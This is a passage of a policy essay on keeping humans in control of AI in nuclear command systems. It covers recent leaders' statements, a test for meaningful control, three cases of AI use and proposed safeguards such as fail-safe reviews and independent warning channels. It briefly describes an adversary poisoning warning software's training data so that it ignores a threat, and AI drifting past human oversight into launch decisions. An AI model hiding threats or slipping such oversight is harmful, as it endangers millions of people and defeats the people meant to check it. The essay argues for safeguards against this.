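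The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in a television interview that they had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives the full remark. No written statement released after the talks recorded such an agreement.

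Bessent's account goes further than the 2024 statement because it also covers conventional war, but it is weaker in other ways. It calls for human involvement in decisions, which is less than human control. He also gave two different standards in one sentence, since banning autonomy in major actions could still allow it in minor ones, while "any military decisions" covers both. A nuclear launch would surely count as major, but a cyberattack on a satellite that relays warnings of nuclear attack might not.

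Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. The leaders' public remarks suggest they want different things. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control.

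### When is a person in control?

A hypothetical officer has thirty seconds to press a button after a computer recommends it. He knows only what the computer shows him, and he expects to lose his post if he hesitates. Hardly anyone would call this control, although it would satisfy the words of the Biden–Xi statement because a person makes the decision.

*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) points out that states have not agreed on what a "human in the loop" means. A reasonable test is whether the person could realistically have stopped a mistake. To do that, the person needs time to think, information that does not all come through the same software, and freedom to refuse.

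These conditions multiply. Suppose an officer faces a false alarm. Let $t$ be the chance that he has enough time, $i$ the chance that, given time, he finds independent evidence of the error, and $r$ the chance that he then refuses to go along with it. The chance that he stops the mistake is

$$t \times i \times r.$$

If each probability is 0.9, he stops it 73 per cent of the time. If all his information comes through the faulty software and $i$ falls to 0.1, he stops it only 8 per cent of the time, even though he is just as brave and unhurried as before.

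Freedom to refuse depends partly on what happens if the person does nothing. If a system launches weapons unless someone objects, an officer who hesitates or faints has in effect agreed. Under human control, inaction should prevent a launch. What people must be free to refuse also depends on their role. A president must be free to reject advice, and a warning officer must be free to reject an alarm. Launch crews need only be able to refuse invalid or illegal orders, because letting them refuse any order they disliked would weaken deterrence.

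Human control was weak in places by this test even before AI. A president who has eight minutes to decide how to respond to a missile fired from near the coast has little time to think, whether software or an officer prepared the briefing.

### Three cases

**AI filters the warning data.** Suppose sensors record 1,000 objects in a day, and software passes on the ten that look most like missiles. Officers can reject a false alarm among those ten, but they cannot overrule the software about the other 990 because they never see them. Mennesson and Harjani warn that an enemy could tamper with the training data so that the software ignores a particular threat, perhaps without anyone noticing until a crisis.

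Spot checks help somewhat. If the software wrongly discarded 2 per cent of the objects it rejected, a daily check of 50 rejected objects would have about a 64 per cent chance of exposing the problem ($1-0.98^{50}$), but only a 5 per cent chance of including any particular rejected missile. The officers have real control only if they have another source of information, such as a radar display that bypasses the filter, that could reveal an attack the software missed or contradict one it reported. Without it, the president would still make the decision to launch, but he would base it on an assessment that no one could check.

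**AI writes the only options.** Kimball fears that commanders under pressure will receive "algorithm-generated menus" that leave out creative solutions. The president already chooses from prepared plans, but he can question the commanders whose staff wrote them. If software wrote the list during the crisis, perhaps nobody in the conference could explain why it left out options such as sending the enemy a private message or waiting for a second radar report.

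The president is free to refuse every option, but he may lack the time and information to think of a better one. It matters a great deal whether the software drafts plans in peacetime or during a crisis. In peacetime, officers can spend months criticising and rewriting them. In a speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Kimball warned that speed may weaken oversight of the plans as well as of the final decision. Officers would therefore have to use those months to review the plans. If the software writes the list of options during a crisis, human control requires that a person has added options, that doing nothing is always among them, and that the president can talk to someone who disagrees with the software.

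**AI relays the order.** Here the president has already decided, and the danger is that the forces receive a different order, or none. If the software only picks a route for a sealed message, it can delay or lose the order, but any change would make the crew's authentication check fail, so people still control its contents. An AI that composed the launch message from a recording of the president's conference would be much more dangerous, because a misunderstanding could become a valid order. An AI that sent a stored order after concluding that the president was dead would also be much more dangerous.

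The sealed-message arrangement passes the test most easily of the three cases, provided that people create and authenticate the order and can cancel it by the same routes before launch. AI in a warning filter deserves more worry than AI in the launch chain, though many people would find the latter more alarming.

The Biden–Xi statement would permit all three uses, because a president still makes the decision in each. The Western promise covers all three, but its word "involvement" is vague enough that an officer watching a screen might satisfy it. This is already a practical problem. The speech also quotes the commander of US nuclear forces, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to his command's mission, including analyzing large streams of data.

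### Proposed safeguards

Specialists have proposed ways to turn the principle into rules and equipment. A rival could check some of these far more easily than others:

| Safeguard | Risk it addresses | Could a rival verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe reviews | Accidental or unauthorised use through unnoticed flaws | That a review took place, but not what it found |
| Independent warning channels | One faulty program misleading everyone | The large sensors, but not how they connect |
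| Limits on AI in chosen functions | Software drifting into the launch decision | Hardly at all |
| Testing | Failure under attack or in unusual conditions | Published methods, but not secret results |
| More decision time | Launch on a false alarm | Some physical steps, but not secret orders |
| Crisis hotlines | Mistaking an accident for an attack | Yes, by using them |
| Pledges not to attack NC3 | Decapitation, or an intrusion that looks like it | Open attacks, but not hidden intrusions |

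A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of nuclear and related systems, meant to make accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use as unlikely as possible. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams argues that earlier reviews relied on assumptions that AI may undermine, including that systems behave as designed and can be tested adequately. She also wants reviewers to look beyond nuclear command, control and communications, because AI used for intelligence or cyber operations can change how leaders interpret a warning. A state benefits from such a review even if its rivals do not conduct one, so it need not wait for an agreement.

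An independent warning channel, with its own software as well as its own sensors, would directly remedy the problem with the filter in the first case. It requires money and staff, so governments will be tempted to merge it with the main channel later.

Limiting AI requires deciding which functions to restrict. In February 2026, more than 60 specialists met in Washington and sorted the nuclear uses of AI into eight groups, from weapons research and maintenance to directing forces. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), they thought research might be among the safer uses and that decision support could carry extreme risks. The Federation suggests barring AI from launch authority and creating "firebreaks", so that a tool approved for maintenance could not be used to advise leaders without a new review, new tests and new permission.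 Kimball uses the same word for automatic blocks inside command systems that would stop AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. The Federation's version looks easier to achieve, because an automatic block would first have to recognise which actions lead to escalation.

Testing is difficult because AI models can be excellent at one task and unexpectedly poor at a similar one. The Federation wants tests designed for each use of AI in nuclear systems. These would cover false alarms, deliberate deception, changes in performance over time, and how officers and software work together, since officers who misunderstand accurate software can still make bad decisions. Rivals could compare testing methods without revealing their results.

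The time that AI saves on assessment helps only if leaders use it to think rather than to send the order sooner. One participant at the Washington meeting argued that delay can itself calm a crisis, because slow human channels leave room for diplomacy. Kimball goes further, proposing that states give up plans for prompt retaliation. Storing warheads apart from missiles would force a delay that a rival could partly observe, but it would expose a state with no submarines at sea to a disarming strike. A state with survivable submarines could instead decide not to launch its silo missiles on warning. That would be cheaper and would leave its forces as they are, but no rival could confirm it.

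Hotlines are the easiest measure to verify, because each side can test the line every day. But a working line doesn't guarantee that the person at the other end is telling the truth. Hotlines would be most useful after an AI accident, when one government needs to tell the other quickly that a strange launch, intrusion or drone flight was not the start of an attack. Both sides would have to agree beforehand how to prove that a call is genuine, since AI can imitate a leader's voice.

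### Promising not to attack nuclear command

A pledge not to attack NC3 would limit what a state does to its rival's network, while most of the other measures apply to its own. It would cover both deliberate decapitation strikes and limited operations that the rival might mistake for the start of one. Kimball worries that autonomous weapons with AI-assisted targeting might hit sites connected with nuclear weapons and provoke nuclear retaliation. He writes that India attacked such sites during its 2025 war with Pakistan. No nuclear retaliation followed, but one case is a poor guide to how a state would react if it thought it was losing its ability to retaliate.

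The first difficulty is defining what the pledge protects. A commander would be reluctant to spare a satellite that carried nuclear warnings but was also guiding missiles towards his ships. A list of protected systems would make the pledge clear, but an enemy that broke its word could use the list to choose targets. States could start with a few well-known systems that have little use in a conventional battle, such as early-warning satellites and the main warning radars.

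Cyber operations are harder still, because a spy and a saboteur may get into a network in the same way. A state that promised only not to attack could remain in its rival's network, ready to attack, and call it espionage. A promise not to enter the network would be clearer, because any intrusion the defender traced to its rival would break it. But the defender could not be sure of detecting every intruder, and intelligence agencies would resist giving up a way to learn whether an attack was coming.

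### Are unverifiable pledges empty?

Sceptics say that a state can make or break a promise without consequence if nobody can check it. A state planning to automate its forces would sign as readily as one that was not, so its rivals would learn very little from the signature.

The force of this objection depends on how differently sincere and insincere governments would behave. Suppose outsiders think a government is as likely as not to be sincere about keeping people in control. If 95 per cent of sincere governments and 80 per cent of insincere ones would sign a bare pledge, a signature raises the chance that the government is sincere only to $0.95/(0.95+0.80) \approx 54$ per cent. Kimball proposes independent audits and regular reports by military officials. If 95 per cent of sincere governments but only 30 per cent of insincere ones would accept those measures, acceptance would raise the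 chance to 76 per cent. But sincere governments also have secrets to protect. If only half of them would accept, the chance would be about 63 per cent.

Supporters of the pledges can reasonably reply that most states would keep a promise of human control over launch decisions even if nobody checked. A state that promises to limit its missiles may gain by secretly building more, but hardly any leader wants a computer that can start a nuclear war without him. The promise may be most useful at home, where officers and legislators can cite it against a contractor's proposal or a hurried plan. Mennesson and Harjani also suggest that the nuclear states opposed the UN resolution because even a nonbinding text creates expectations.

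The reply is much weaker when applied to warning and advice. A government that fears its rival will react faster has a strong reason to let AI do more of this work, and to call the result human control because a president still gives the order. Pledges are therefore most believable when states have little reason to break them. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) likewise finds that rivalry and uneven commitments limit what the resolution can achieve.

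States could make their promises about warning and advice more specific without opening their networks to inspectors. For example, a government could state publicly that no alarm reaches its leader until officers have checked it through a channel that uses no AI, and that people write at least some of the options the leader receives. A rival could not verify either claim directly, but officers, auditors and legislators with access to secret information could, and they would know what to check.
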